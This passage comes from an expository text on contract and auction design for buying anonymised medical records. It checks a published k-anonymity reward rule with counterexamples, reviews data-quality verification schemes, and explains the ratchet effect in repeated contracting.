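Eldosouky and colleagues do not check their rule against the original incentive constraints, but a small example is enough to do so. Let the net cost equal *k*, so *m* = 1, and let one organisation use *k* = 3 and the other *k* = 7.

The rule sets the reward for *k* = 7 at 7 ÷ (1/7) = 49. For *k* = 3, the net cost divided by θ is only 9, so the rule raises that reward to 49 as well.

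| | Takes the *k* = 3 contract | Takes the *k* = 7 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation that uses *k* = 3 | 49/3 − 3 = 13.3 | 49/3 − 7 = 9.3 |
| Organisation that uses *k* = 7 | 49/7 − 3 = 4 | 49/7 − 7 = 0 |

The organisation that uses *k* = 7 earns nothing from its own contract and 4 from the other, so it chooses the other. The rule therefore violates incentive compatibility, even though it satisfies the ordering of rewards.

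The mistake lies in the step from two constraints to their sum. If two inequalities hold, their sum holds too, but the sum can hold when one of them fails. Here the *k* = 3 organisation prefers its own contract by 4 and the *k* = 7 organisation prefers the wrong one by 4, so the sum comes out at exactly zero and passes. (The paper also states the ordering as a strict inequality, which the sum does not imply and which two rewards of 49 do not satisfy.)

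### Why no other rewards would work

Changing the rewards cannot fix this example. Let *D* be the extra net cost of *k*_H over *k*_L, and suppose both organisations have the same cost and trust parameters.

1. The organisation at *k*_H stays with its own contract only if *r*_H/*k*_H − *r*_L/*k*_H is at least *D*. Multiplying by *k*_H gives *r*_H − *r*_L ≥ *k*_H × *D*.
2. The organisation at *k*_L stays with its own contract only if *r*_H/*k*_L − *r*_L/*k*_L is at most *D*. Multiplying by *k*_L gives *r*_H − *r*_L ≤ *k*_L × *D*.
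3. If net cost rises with *k*, then *D* is positive and *k*_H × *D* is larger than *k*_L × *D*. No difference in rewards can satisfy both conditions.

In the example *D* is 4, so the reward for *k* = 7 would have to exceed the reward for *k* = 3 by at least 28 and at most 12, which is impossible. Either organisation saves 4 by moving from *k* = 7 to *k* = 3. The *k* = 7 organisation receives only a seventh of any increase in the reward, so the collector has to offer 28 more to keep it there. But the *k* = 3 organisation would receive a third of the same increase, or 9.3, so it would spend 4 to move to *k* = 7.

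Single crossing fails here. In the example of Birch's archive, the type with the lower cost delivered more, and a suitable price for extra detail could separate the types. In this model, the more expensive task goes to the organisation that gains the least from each euro of reward. Adding more organisations does not help, because the argument applies to any pair with different levels.

Differences in cost might separate the two organisations. Suppose each organisation's cost per unit of *k* is the same whichever contract it takes. Rewards that separate the two exist if the *k* = 7 organisation's net cost per unit is at most three-sevenths of the other's. With net costs of 0.4 and 1 per unit, for example, the collector could offer 20.5 for *k* = 7 and 9 for *k* = 3. But the higher headline reward then goes to the organisation that anonymises more, the reverse of the paper's ordering.

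### When more anonymisation costs less

The proof does not cover cases where the net cost falls as *k* rises, and the paper's simulation is one of them. The paper reports γ = 1 but no value for |*V*|. The organisations' choices when there are no attacks narrow the range of possible values for |*V*|.

When the data are worth 10, an organisation earns 9 − 3*m* with *k* = 3 and 8 − 7*m* with *k* = 7. It chooses *k* = 7, so *m* must be below −0.25. When the data are worth 20, it earns 18 − 3*m* with *k* = 3 and 16 − 7*m* with *k* = 7. It chooses *k* = 3, so *m* must be above −0.5. If the logarithm has base 10, the only whole number for |*V*| that fits is 2, which makes *m* about −0.4.

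When *m* is negative, the trust benefit exceeds the cost of anonymising at every level. At *m* = −0.4, an organisation gains 1.2 by sharing at *k* = 3 and 2.8 by sharing at *k* = 7 before any payment, so the collector does not need to pay it to participate.

The reward rule then produces negative rewards, −3.6 for *k* = 3 and −19.6 for *k* = 7, so the organisations pay to hand over their records. These fees still violate incentive compatibility. The *k* = 7 organisation breaks even on its own contract but would earn about 0.69 by taking the *k* = 3 contract, since sharing at that level is worth 1.2 to it and its share of the fee is 3.6/7.

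The same thing happens for any negative *m*, just as the *k* = 7 organisation switches for any positive *m*. Yet one of the paper's charts shows three organisations that each do best with the contract meant for them. The rule cannot produce that result for organisations with the same cost and trust parameters, whatever their values. Eldosouky and colleagues say they maintained the incentive constraints when they set the rewards for this chart, so they may have adjusted the rewards.

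Working contracts do exist when net cost falls with *k*. At *m* = −0.4, the reward for *k* = 3 must exceed the reward for *k* = 7 by between 4.8 and 11.2, but the rule sets the difference at 16, which is too large.

A hospital could also have a net cost that falls with *k* but stays positive, perhaps because it must pay for legal review whatever it shares and fears the consequences of sharing at a low *k*. Suppose that net cost is 7 at *k* = 3 and 3 at *k* = 7. The rule then offers 21 for either level. The *k* = 3 organisation breaks even on its own contract and would earn 21/3 − 3 = 4 from the other, so this time it is the one that switches. The collector can prevent that by raising the reward for *k* = 3 to 33. Even where a solution exists, then, the rewards must differ by the right amount as well as be in the right order.

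### Does the collector gain?

The paper concludes that the collector can "economically benefit by incentivizing more organizations to share their data". Its charts show how trust develops and what the organisations and the attacker choose and earn, but none of them plots the collector's profit.

In the simulation, the collector's payoff is always positive because the rewards are set 10% or 20% below the value of the data. For data worth 100, the payoff formula gives (100 − 90)/3 = 3.3 from an organisation at *k* = 3 and (100 − 80)/7 = 2.9 from one at *k* = 7. But under the model's formulas, these organisations would share even without a reward. They would choose *k* = 7, where they gain most, and the collector would earn 100/7 = 14.3 from each, more than four times what it earns when it pays them. Attacks would not change their choice, because an organisation loses only its reward in a breach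 and there would be no reward to lose.

The comparison assumes the collector's payoff formula is correct, but the formula does not match the organisations' payoffs in the game. An organisation at *k* = 3 receives a third of the headline reward under the contracts but all of it in the simulated game. If the collector actually paid 90 for records that anonymisation had reduced to a value of 33.3, it would lose 56.7.

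The contracts' participation constraint also leaves out the chance of a breach, although the organisations' payoff in the game includes it. In the example where *k* is an organisation's net cost, an organisation with *k* = 7 is paid 7, which exactly covers its cost. If the other organisation has *k* = 3, the first can expect to keep only 81% of its payment under a background-knowledge attack. It would lose 1.36 on average, so it should refuse the contract.

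### What does the organisation know that the collector does not?

A menu of contracts is useful when an organisation has private information, but the anonymity level *k* is visible in the file. Eldosouky and colleagues assume that even the attacker can work it out from the structure of the data. The collector could instead announce a payment for each level and check *k* on delivery by counting matching records.

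The incentive constraint makes sense only if *k* is a fixed trait of the organisation, not just a property of the file it delivers. Under the constraint, an organisation of type 1/7 that takes the contract for *k* = 3 bears the cost of *k* = 3 but still receives a seventh of the reward. Yet it has delivered a file with *k* = 3, so by the model's definition its type should be 1/3.

If the payment depended on the file instead, organisations with the same costs would all face the same choice. Under the rule's rewards of 49, each would earn 13.3 from the *k* = 3 contract and nothing from the *k* = 7 contract, so all would choose *k* = 3.

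The collector could do still better by choosing the level itself and paying only the net cost. With data worth 60 and a net cost equal to *k*, its profit would be 60/*k* − *k*:

| Level | Value after anonymisation | Payment | Collector's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 7 | 8.6 | 7 | 1.6 |
| *k* = 3 | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| *k* = 1 | 60 | 1 | 59 |

It would ask for *k* = 1, which means no anonymisation, and the organisations would agree because less anonymisation saves them money. Adding the chance of a breach to the participation constraint would hardly change this, because an organisation that stands to lose only its reward needs little compensation when the reward is small. But a hospital can lose far more from a breach than it earned from the sale, and the model has no term for that loss.

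### A possible repair

That missing loss is a natural choice for the hidden type. Xu et al. and Khalili et al. already treat people's concern for privacy as private information and let the contract set the level of protection. The same structure works for *k*-anonymity.

Suppose a hospital's expected loss is *x* if it shares its records without anonymising them, and *x*/*k* if it shares them at anonymisation level *k*. The hospital knows *x* and the collector does not. The contract specifies *k* and a reward, which the collector pays in full. In thousands of euros, *x* is equally likely to be 60 or 90, and the records are worth 60/√*k* to the collector. This example omits the processing cost, which is known.

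This is the earlier problem of Birch's archive with 1/*k* in place of detail. A more sensitive hospital loses more from every reduction in *k*, so single crossing holds. The virtual cost is 60 for the less sensitive type and 90 + (90 − 60) = 120 for the more sensitive type. Setting the marginal value of 1/*k* equal to the virtual cost gives *k* = (virtual cost/30)².

| | *x* = 60 | *x* = 90 |
|---|---|---|
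| *k* if the collector knows *x* | 4 | 9 |
| *k* if it does not | 4 | 16 |
| Value to the collector | 30 | 15 |
| Expected loss from exposure | 15 | 5.63 |
| Reward | 16.88 | 5.63 |
| Hospital's profit | 1.88 | 0 |

Now both constraints hold. The less sensitive hospital earns 1.88 from either contract, so it has no reason to switch. The more sensitive hospital would lose 5.63 if it took the contract for *k* = 4. The collector earns 11.25 on average, compared with 12.5 if it knew *x*. To limit the rent, it asks the more sensitive hospital for more anonymisation than it would if it knew *x*.

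The private loss can also include risks that *k* does not measure. Eldosouky and colleagues exclude datasets in which many people share the same sensitive value, but a liver clinic's records may be like that. Such a clinic would have a higher *x* than a general hospital, and would choose a contract with a higher *k* or not take part.

Adding the attacker back into the model is harder. The hospital's expected loss would become *x* times the probability of a breach, which still falls as *k* rises but also depends on what other hospitals do. Suppose Birch has an *x* of 90 and uses *k* = 7, and the attacker uses background knowledge. Birch's expected loss is 11.9 if Cedar also uses *k* = 7 and 17.5 if Cedar uses *k* = 3. A collector that buys more detailed records from Cedar would therefore have to pay Birch 5.6 more for the same file. Those records might also attract an attacker who would otherwise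 have stayed out.

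## How can the collector pay for quality it cannot see in advance?

Suppose the collector pays Ash €30 for every record, and a genuine record costs Ash €15 to prepare. Ash makes a profit of €15,000 on a file of 1,000 genuine records. If it adds 1,000 invented patients or slightly altered copies, which cost almost nothing, its profit rises to about €45,000. Ash also has no reason to check dates or read scans carefully, because a careless record earns the same €30. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, point out that paying by dataset size rewards large fabricated datasets.

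A collector that mistakes information on 1,000 patients for information on 2,000 loses money and also trusts its results too much. In a single sale, it cannot threaten to buy elsewhere next time, so the contract itself has to make it profitable to supply good records.

### An auction that ranks sellers by information

Hu and colleagues base an auction on their measure of cost per unit of information. Each organisation names a price per record, and the one with the lowest *score* wins. The score is the price times *V*, which is larger when each record reveals less. This first version assumes that the collector knows every organisation's *V*.

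The collector also has to decide how many records, *n*, to buy. It puts a money value β, the accuracy weight, on each unit of squared error and wants to minimise β*V*/*n* + price × *n*, so the best number is *n* = √(β*V*/price).

Suppose β is 900 and two organisations, A and B, take part. A's cost is €2 per record and its *V* is 4. B's cost is €1 per record and its *V* is 9. Each asks for exactly its cost.

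1. A wins with a score of 2 × 4 = 8 against B's 1 × 9 = 9.
2. The collector pays A the price at which A's score would equal B's, 9/4 = €2.25 per record.
3. At that price it buys √(900 × 4/2.25) = 40 records.

A receives €90, spends €80 and earns €10. The squared error is 4/40 = 0.1, which the collector counts as a €90 loss, so its total cost, including the payment, is €180.

As in Ghosh and Roth's auction, A cannot gain by misstating its cost. If it asked for €2.20, it would sell on the same terms, but if it asked for €2.30, it would lose the sale. If its true cost were €2.50, it could still win by asking for €2, but it would spend €100 to receive €90.

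A collector that knew both costs would buy about 42 records from A at €2 each, for a total cost of €170. The auction costs 6% more, and this gap depends only on the ratio of the two lowest scores. Unlike the menus in earlier sections, the auction does not require the collector to know how likely each cost is, but it needs a competitor with a similar score.

### What A gains by exaggerating

Usually the collector does not know *V* and has to ask A. If nobody checks the answer, A does best to overstate how informative its records are.

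| | A claims its true *V* of 4 | A claims a *V* of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per record | €2.25 | €4.50 |
| Records sold | 40 | 20 |
| Payment | €90 | €90 |
| A's cost | €80 | €40 |
| A's profit | €10 | €50 |
| Squared error | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The payment stays at €90 because the collector believes it is buying the same amount of information in both cases, although it actually gets half as much.

B can lie too. If A claims 2 and B claims 1, B wins with a score of 1 against 4 and sells 15 records for €60, so the collector buys from the wrong organisation. The squared error is then 9/15 = 0.6, and the total cost to the collector is €600, more than three times what it would be with honest claims.

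### A check that can void the contract

Hu and colleagues let the collector estimate *V* from the delivered records and void the contract if the estimate is higher than the claim. The organisation then receives nothing but has already paid to prepare the records. If the estimate were perfect, A would lose €40 by claiming 2. Overstating *V* would also reduce A's profit. At a claim of 4.25, A would have to supply 42.5 records for the same €90, and its profit would fall to €5. With a perfect estimate, both organisations would therefore earn the most by claiming their true *V*.

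In practice, any estimate of *V* contains error. When the collector wants an average and the records follow a normal distribution, *V* is the variance of the records. The variance of a sample falls above the true value about half the time, so a strict check, which voids the contract whenever the sample variance exceeds the claim, rejects about half of all honest files. An honest A would always spend €80 but receive €90 only about half the time, so it would stay away. To break even, it must pass with a probability of at least 80/90, or 8/9. This minimum is A's score divided by B's, so the closer the two scores are, the more lenient the check has to be.

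A lenient check voids the contract only if the sample variance is above a threshold that an honest organisation would exceed 5% of the time. The next table compares the two checks for normally distributed records.

| A's claim | Records | Passes strict check | Expected profit | Passes lenient check | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4% | −€37 | 28% | −€15 |
| 3 | 30 | 17% | −€45 | 68% | €1 |
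| 3.7 | 37 | 40% | −€38 | 90% | €7 |
| 4 (true) | 40 | 53% | −€32 | 95% | €5.50 |

The lenient check removes the gain from claiming 2, but A still does slightly better by shading its claim to about 3.7.

This result depends on a lower limit for claims. If A could claim 0.2, the collector would buy only two records, too few for a reliable test. A would pass the lenient check about a third of the time and earn €26 on average. Hu and colleagues avoid this by restricting claims to a known range, which guarantees a minimum purchase.

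The remaining distortion shrinks as the collector buys more. If β is 90,000 instead of 900, an honest A sells 400 records, and its best claim is about 4.08, which errs on the cautious side by only 2%. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, for large purchases, an organisation does nearly as well as it can by claiming slightly more than the true *V* and adding a small mark-up to its price. The mark-up keeps the organisation from winning at a price that would not cover the risk of failing the check. For typical tests, both adjustments shrink roughly in proportion to √(log *n*/*n*), so a purchase of 10,000 records distorts claims about a seventh as much as a purchase of 100.

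The numerical study uses a collection of images that many people have labelled. The collector wants to know how often an image classifier agrees with a human. Ten simulated sellers differ in how many independent labels they provide per image. The collector cannot verify this number by counting labels, because a seller might reuse labels or hire people who tend to agree. Without a check, a seller does best to exaggerate its quality as much as possible. With a lenient check, it slightly understates its quality, and with a strict one it understates it much more. Under both checks, the understatement shrinks as the collector puts more weight on accuracy, and it shrinks faster under the lenient one. The lenient check also makes it worthwhile for many more sellers to take part. The simulation calculates the sellers' best strategies and does not test how real sellers behave.

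In the main version of the model, the collector keeps the records even after voiding the contract. A collector that runs the test itself would therefore save €90 by failing a good file, so both sides would want someone neutral to run it.

The check can also miss tampering, because the model assumes that organisations can lie about their costs and quality but cannot tamper with the records. If A collects 20 records and delivers each twice with small edits, the variance hardly changes, so A is about as likely to pass as with 40 genuine records, and it earns €50 if it does. Invented records that all lie close together would do even better, since they would make the file look unusually precise.

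### Comparing one file with another

The collector can catch invented records by checking them against another organisation's data. In Chen and colleagues' marketplace for estimating an average, the cheapest organisation collects nearly all the records and the second-cheapest collects just one, as a check. The collector then lowers the payment in proportion to the squared gap between the two averages. It adds the expected size of this deduction to the payment in advance, so an honest organisation loses nothing on average.

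The deduction is *cN*²/σ² times the squared gap, where *c* is the cost per record, *N* the number of records requested and σ² their variance. With a cost of €2, 40 records and a variance of 4, the deduction is €800 times the squared gap. The table shows why collecting 40 records is A's best choice if the other organisation is honest.

| What A does | A's cost | Expected deduction | Result compared with honesty |
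|---|---|---|---|
| Collects 40 records | €80 | €3,280 | – |
| Collects 20 and copies each | €40 | €3,360 | −€40 |
| Collects 80 and submits 40 with the same average | €160 | €3,240 | −€40 |
| Invents 40 with an average that is off by 1 | €0 | €4,000 | −€640 |

The deductions are very large compared with A's cost because the other organisation's single record is a very noisy check. Before adding A's share of the marketplace's surplus, its payment would be negative about 31% of the time, so A would owe the collector money. If the other organisation also collected 40 records, the typical swing in A's payment would fall from about €4,600 to about €230, but the collector would have to pay this more expensive organisation for 39 more records.

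The scheme also assumes that A has no idea what the average is. If A could guess it to within 0.45, less than a quarter of the spread between individual patients, A would do better by inventing the whole file. Hospitals can often base such a guess on published averages. Two organisations could also agree on an invented figure, which would make the gap zero. Chen and colleagues prove that no scheme can make honest collection the best choice regardless of what the others do, because if nobody else collects data, there is no real data to compare an invented file with.

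Comparing averages works poorly for records that do not follow a normal distribution. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares whole distributions instead. To score Ash, the collector picks one record at random from the other hospitals, for example a patient with a blood value of 50. It then compares the share of the other hospitals' remaining records that lie at or below 50 with the share predicted from Ash's file. If the actual share is 60% and the prediction is 55%, Ash's penalty score is 0.05² = 0.0025. If an invented file leads to a prediction of 90%, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. For text or images, a neural network first turns each item into a list of numbers, and the collector scores each number separately.

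In one version, everyone shares the same prior beliefs about the data, and the collector uses them to make the best possible prediction from the submitted file. Honesty is then exactly optimal for an organisation if the others are honest. Even realistic invented records cannot help, because they add no information to the genuine ones. In the simpler version without prior beliefs, lying can lower the expected score by at most 0.0005 when the collector compares two sets of 1,000 records. Both versions also reward an organisation for submitting more genuine data.

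Clinton and colleagues tested the simpler version on written questions and photographs of flowers, using fakes produced by small generative models. Adding 500 invented questions to a file of 500 real ones raised the average score from 0.0003 to 0.0011. Standard statistical tests also penalised these fakes. However, in a simulation with yes-or-no data, Clinton and colleagues tried two ways of padding the file. Each of three standard tests rewarded at least one of them, while the new method rewarded neither.

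### When real differences look like cheating

Both comparison methods assume that all organisations draw their records from the same distribution, so neither suits a comparison of Ash's check-up patients with Birch's liver patients. Chen and colleagues also require the distribution to be normal with a known variance, while Clinton and colleagues allow any shape.

If hospital A's patients really do have an average 1 higher than those of the hospital it is compared with, an honest A loses an extra €800 under Chen and colleagues' formula, on records that cost it €80 to collect. Under the other method, if 60% of patients elsewhere have a blood value of 50 or less but only 20% of Birch's do, Birch's score at 50 is about 0.16, and more genuine records from Birch would not lower it.

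Such a payment also gives Birch a reason to falsify its data. Birch could avoid the deduction by dropping its sickest patients or shifting its figures towards the expected average, and the collector would lose the cases it wanted from a liver unit.

Comparing only patients of similar age and diagnosis would not account for differences in hospitals' equipment and referral patterns. The collector could test the records more directly using patients who attend two hospitals. If Birch and Cedar both treated the same person, their records should agree on that person's year of birth and chronic conditions, even if the hospitals' other patients are very different. This test covers only shared patients and the facts that both hospitals recorded.

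### Paying for results

A collector can also test whether the records are useful. In *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues, 2024), an organisation gathers data, trains a predictive model on them and delivers the model. The collector cannot see how many records the organisation gathered (a hidden-action problem), so it pays according to the model's accuracy on a test set that the organisation has never seen.

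The expected accuracy is 1 − θ − *d*/*n*^*p*, where θ is the error that no amount of data can remove, and *d* and *p* describe how quickly the remaining error shrinks as the number of records *n* grows. The contract is *linear*, meaning it pays a fixed sum multiplied by the measured accuracy.

Suppose θ is 0.1, *d* is 10 and *p* is 1. Each record costs the organisation €25, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth €1,000 to the collector.

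| | Collector sees the number of records | Linear contract |
|---|---|---|
| Records gathered | 200 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Expected payment | €5,000 | €20,000 |
| Organisation's profit | €0 | €17,500 |
| Collector's gain | €80,000 | €60,000 |

The linear contract here pays €25,000 times the accuracy, and the collector keeps 75% of the full-information benchmark. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that a suitable linear contract always secures at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of that benchmark. If records are cheap enough and θ is not too high, the collector needs to know only *p* and what accuracy is worth to it to set the rate. If it also knew θ and the cost per record, it could lower the rate to just under €10,000 and keep about 83% of the benchmark.

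The guarantee holds even if the test set contains a single case. The organisation receives €25,000 if the model gets that case right and nothing otherwise. Its expected payment is the same as with a large test set, so it gathers the same number of records. This works only for an organisation that does not mind risk. Using 100 test cases reduces the typical swing in the payment from €10,000 to €1,000. A test of this size is practical because checking a complex model takes far fewer records than training one.

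If the collector does not know θ, it cannot easily tell whether low accuracy is due to a hard problem or to an organisation that made little effort. When it can measure accuracy precisely, its best menu of contracts has the familiar form, except that an easy problem takes the place of a low cost.

In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model, the organisation also chooses how carefully to label its records. It chooses the same level of care whatever accuracy it is aiming for, and a collector that knows the cost of labelling can work out that level. To know that cost, the collector would need to know whether Ash employs its own labelling team.

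Results-based payment rewards duplicate or invented records only if they improve the model. It also works when hospitals differ, as long as the test cases resemble the patients the collector will use the model on. But it requires a task with a measurable result, which a collector that wants a general archive for future research doesn't have.

### Free samples before the sale

All of these checks come after the hospital has done the work. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* studies sellers that can offer a few records in advance. Each seller commits to a number of free records before it knows how good its data will be for a particular buyer. The buyer uses the variance of the free records to update its estimate of each seller's variance, then buys from the seller whose estimated variance multiplied by virtual cost is lowest.

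Showing a convincing sample can reduce a good seller's sales. Suppose a seller's records have a variance of either 1 or 100, with a 60% chance of 1. Without samples, the buyer assumes an average variance of 40.6. The number of records it buys is proportional to the square root of the believed variance, so a seller that proves its variance is 1 sells 84% fewer records at the same virtual cost. If the sample looks bad, the believed variance rises towards 100, and the seller can beat competitors that show no samples only if its virtual cost is less than about two-fifths of theirs.

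For any number of sellers, there is an equilibrium in which nobody offers free sample records if the gap in quality is large enough. But for any given gap, having enough sellers leads all of them to offer the maximum. In simulations with two to ten sellers and a maximum of five free records, sellers always offered all five when there were ten of them. With fewer sellers, they could also offer two or none.

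Complete silence may be rare among hospitals. In the simulations with five sellers, it was one equilibrium, alongside another with two free records, when poor sellers' standard deviation was 140 to 250 times that of good sellers. At a ratio of 140, a poor seller's record carries about 1/20,000 as much information as a good seller's. Hospitals that measure the same thing are unlikely to differ that much.

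The model assumes that the free records are a random draw from the data the buyer would purchase. A hospital that picks its own sample can choose its tidiest files, so the collector should select the record numbers itself. The model also assumes that all sellers' data have the same average, so low variance in the sample does not rule out a systematic error.

### Why anonymised records are harder to check

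Noise added to protect patients looks like poor quality. If A adds noise with a variance of 4 to records whose variance is already 4, its *V* doubles to 8, its score doubles to 16, and it loses the auction to B. If A instead claims the *V* of its original records, it will probably fail the check. Under Chen and colleagues' payment rule, the same noise raises A's expected deduction by €80, which is as much as the records cost to collect.

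A collector that knows how much noise to expect can allow for it, but needs far more records to judge quality. Suppose a measurement lies between 0 and 1 and has a variance of 0.01 at one hospital and 0.04 at another. The collector can tell the two apart with about 14 records, at a 5% risk of error either way. If each hospital protects every record with Laplace noise at an ε of 1, both variances rise by 2. The collector must then distinguish 2.01 from 2.04, which takes roughly 240,000 records.

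*k*-anonymity makes copied records harder to detect. Records in a *k*-anonymous file are supposed to match on identifying attributes, so the collector cannot treat such matches as a sign of copying. A hospital could copy every record once and reach *k* = 2 without removing any detail. The file would pass a check that counts matching records, but each pair would describe a single patient, who would be no better protected than before. Anonymisation also removes the names and dates of birth that would let a collector compare two hospitals' records of the same person.

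Unseen quality is less of a problem when the collector pays for results, because it can test the finished model without seeing the records. But noise added for privacy also lowers the model's accuracy, and therefore the payment. Unless the contract fixes the amount of noise, the collector cannot tell whether a hospital was cautious about privacy or careless with its records. For other purchases, whoever checks the original file before the hospital anonymises it would also have to confirm that the delivered file was made from it.

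## What changes when records are shared again and again?

A test for liver failure goes out of date as treatments and laboratory equipment change, so the company that developed it may want new records every year. By the second year, the company knows Birch's cost, because Birch's first choice of contract revealed it. Birch can foresee this when it makes that choice.

The archive example can be extended to two rounds. In each round, *q* units of detail are still worth 20√*q* thousand euros to the collector. Birch's unit cost is 1 or 2 thousand euros with equal probability and stays the same in both rounds, and a euro in round two counts as much as a euro in round one. In a single round, the collector's best menu lets Birch choose between supplying 100 units for 111.11 thousand euros and 11.11 units for 22.22 thousand, which earns the collector 66.67 thousand on average.

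### A contract for both rounds

If a court will hold the collector to a two-round contract, the collector earns the most, 133.33, by offering the one-round menu twice. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) credit this result partly to Baron and Besanko's *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship* (1984), which studies a regulator that can commit for as long as it deals with a firm.

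To see why nothing does better, suppose that some two-round contract earned more than 133.33. The collector could then toss a coin in a one-round deal, using the first-round terms for heads and the second-round terms for tails. Each type's expected profit from each option would be half of what it was over two rounds, so each type would choose as before. The collector would earn more than 66.67 from a single round, which is impossible. (The coin toss itself cannot help, because each extra unit of detail is worth less than the one before.)

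The collector will be tempted to use what it learned in the first round instead of repeating the menu. If Birch took the large contract, the collector now knows it could get the same 100 units for 100 instead of 111.11. If Birch took the small one, the collector would like to order 25 units for 50, which would raise its second-round profit from 44.44 to 50.

A high-cost Birch would agree to the larger order, since it breaks even either way. But a low-cost Birch that expected this change would take the small contract in round one. It would earn 11.11 in that round and 25 in the next, compared with a total of 22.22 from the large contract over two rounds. The collector therefore has to rule out even changes that both sides would welcome at the time.

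### The ratchet effect

Now suppose the collector can sign contracts for only one round at a time. If Birch has a low cost and reveals it, it will earn nothing in round two, because the collector will pay exactly its cost. If it passes for a high-cost hospital instead, it will earn 25 in round two. Economists call the resulting reluctance to reveal a low cost the *ratchet effect*.

The collector can still separate the types, but it has to pay for the lost 25 in advance, which raises the round-one reward for 100 units from 111.11 to 136.11. Or it can offer both types a reward of 50 for 25 units in round one, learn nothing about which type is which, and use the best one-round menu in round two.

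| | Collector's profit, round one | Collector's profit, round two | Total | Low-cost Birch's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector knows the cost | 75 | 75 | 150 | 0 |
| Binding two-round contract | 66.67 | 66.67 | 133.33 | 22.22 |
| One round at a time, types separate | 54.17 | 75 | 129.17 | 36.11 |
| One round at a time, types pool | 50 | 66.67 | 116.67 | 36.11 |

Separation is the better choice for the collector here. An intermediate arrangement, in which a low-cost Birch reveals its low cost half the time, would earn the collector at most 123.14. The collector loses 4.17 because it cannot commit, but a low-cost Birch gains 13.89. On average, the collector and Birch together are better off, because the second-round deliveries are now efficient.

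Separation becomes less attractive to the collector as the future matters more. If the second contract covered four further batches instead of one, a low-cost Birch would forgo 100 by revealing itself, so the collector would have to offer a reward of 211.11 for the first 100 units. Separating and pooling would then earn the collector the same amount, 316.67. But under separation, a high-cost Birch could deliver the 100 units at a cost of 200, keep the profit of 11.11 and refuse to deal again. To prevent this, the collector would have to order at least 111 units in the first round, which is more than the efficient amount.

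### Why hospitals with similar costs end up in the same contract

When an agent's cost can take only two values, getting each type to reveal its cost is possible but expensive. Laffont and Tirole prove that if costs can take any value in a range and the agent can quit after the first round, no first-round scheme makes every type reveal its cost.

To see why, suppose two of the hospital's possible costs are 1.50 and 1.51 per unit. If both types reveal themselves, the collector will order 43.86 units from the 1.51 type in round two and pay its exact cost. The 1.50 type could pass for the 1.51 type and save 0.01 on each unit, a profit of 0.44, so the collector must pay it at least that much extra in round one. But the 1.51 type could take the same payment and leave. The collector can deter this only by requiring a larger first-round delivery in return for that payment. Each extra unit costs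 the 1.51 type only 0.01 more than it costs the 1.50 type, so the two types' first-round deliveries must differ by at least 43.86 units.

Bringing the costs closer together does not shrink this gap, because the profit from pretending and the deterrent shrink at the same rate. With 101 possible costs, from 1.00 to 2.00 in steps of 0.01, the cheapest hospital, whose efficient delivery is 100 units, would have to deliver almost 5,000 units more than the most expensive one.

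A collector without commitment can therefore sort hospitals into at most a few broad groups. When the types differ little, Laffont and Tirole find that the regulator does best either with a contract that nearly all types share or with a complicated scheme that still mixes very different types. They could not establish whether complete pooling is best. They also mention that garment workers at Levi's hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

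### Promises that fall short of full commitment

Laffont and Tirole identify three obstacles to a binding contract: contracts are costly to write, nobody can fully describe future tasks, and the people in charge change. All three apply to records. For example, a company can hardly specify today which scans it will need in five years. Baron (1991), in *Information, Incentives, and Commitment in Regulatory Mechanisms*, adds that commitment is harder for a government than for a private firm. Courts will usually enforce a contract between firms, but an administration cannot bind its successors. A public health agency may therefore find it harder than a drug company to convince Birch that its terms will last.

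Limiting the hospital's right to leave can help both sides. Baron and Besanko's *Commitment and Fairness in a Continuing Regulatory Relationship* (1987) proposes that the firm agree not to quit as long as later terms cover the cost it has revealed. A hospital with a cost of 1.51 that claimed a cost of 1.50 would have to deliver 44.44 units in round two at a loss of 0.44. That loss is enough to stop it from taking the money and leaving, so even hospitals with very similar costs can receive different contracts. In one of the paper's examples, both the regulator and the firm prefer this arrangement to what they could achieve with no commitment.

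The collector still takes away the hospital's rent after the first round, which weakens the hospital's reason to become more efficient. Suppose Birch has high costs but could lower its unit cost from 2 to 1 by tidying its archive. If the collector had promised to pay 50 for 25 units, Birch would gain 25. If the collector instead lowers the payment to match the new cost, Birch gains nothing and has no reason to do the work. Baron expects the same problem with a regulated firm's investments.

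### When other hospitals are watching

A collector that deals with many hospitals has a reason to keep its word even without a court to enforce it. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025), in *Turning the Ratchet*, study a principal who contracts with a very large number of agents, each with a low or a high cost. The principal can commit only one period at a time, but everyone sees when it breaks a promise. Low-cost agents who have not yet revealed their cost then keep it hidden.

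The threat works only while the principal has something left to learn, so low-cost agents must reveal themselves gradually. In the best arrangement, some do so in every period, and all do so eventually. Each then earns a rent for a limited number of periods, after which the principal pays only the agent's cost. The principal pays as much of the rent as possible early on, because it cannot withhold money it has already paid. But if it pays too much at once, high-cost agents will pretend to have low costs, collect the first payment and leave.

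In the archive example, suppose that 40% of a large number of hospitals have a unit cost of 1, the rest have a unit cost of 2, and money a year later counts for 5% less. A low-cost hospital that hides its cost sells 25 units for 50 and makes a profit of 25 a year, worth 500 in total. The collector can instead offer it 200 a year for 100 units, which gives the hospital a yearly profit of 100. After five such payments and a smaller sixth one, the hospital has received profit worth 500, and the collector then pays only 100 a year for the same 100 units. The hospital is as well off as if it had hidden its cost, and the collector gains 500.

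The collector could save money by stopping the extra payments early. Its promise to keep paying remains credible only if the information it still expects to receive is worth more to it than the payments it still owes. With these figures, this holds if just under a fifth of the remaining low-cost hospitals come forward each year. If a quarter did so, the debts would grow too large. Ekmekci and colleagues find that when people are patient enough, either no agent ever reveals a low cost or all of them eventually do.

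This remedy suits a national research network better than a purchase from Ash, Birch and Cedar. The collector has nothing more to learn once the last low-cost hospital has revealed that its costs are low, and with only three hospitals that will happen soon. Each hospital must also be able to see how the collector treats the others, which confidential contracts would prevent.

### Costs that change over time

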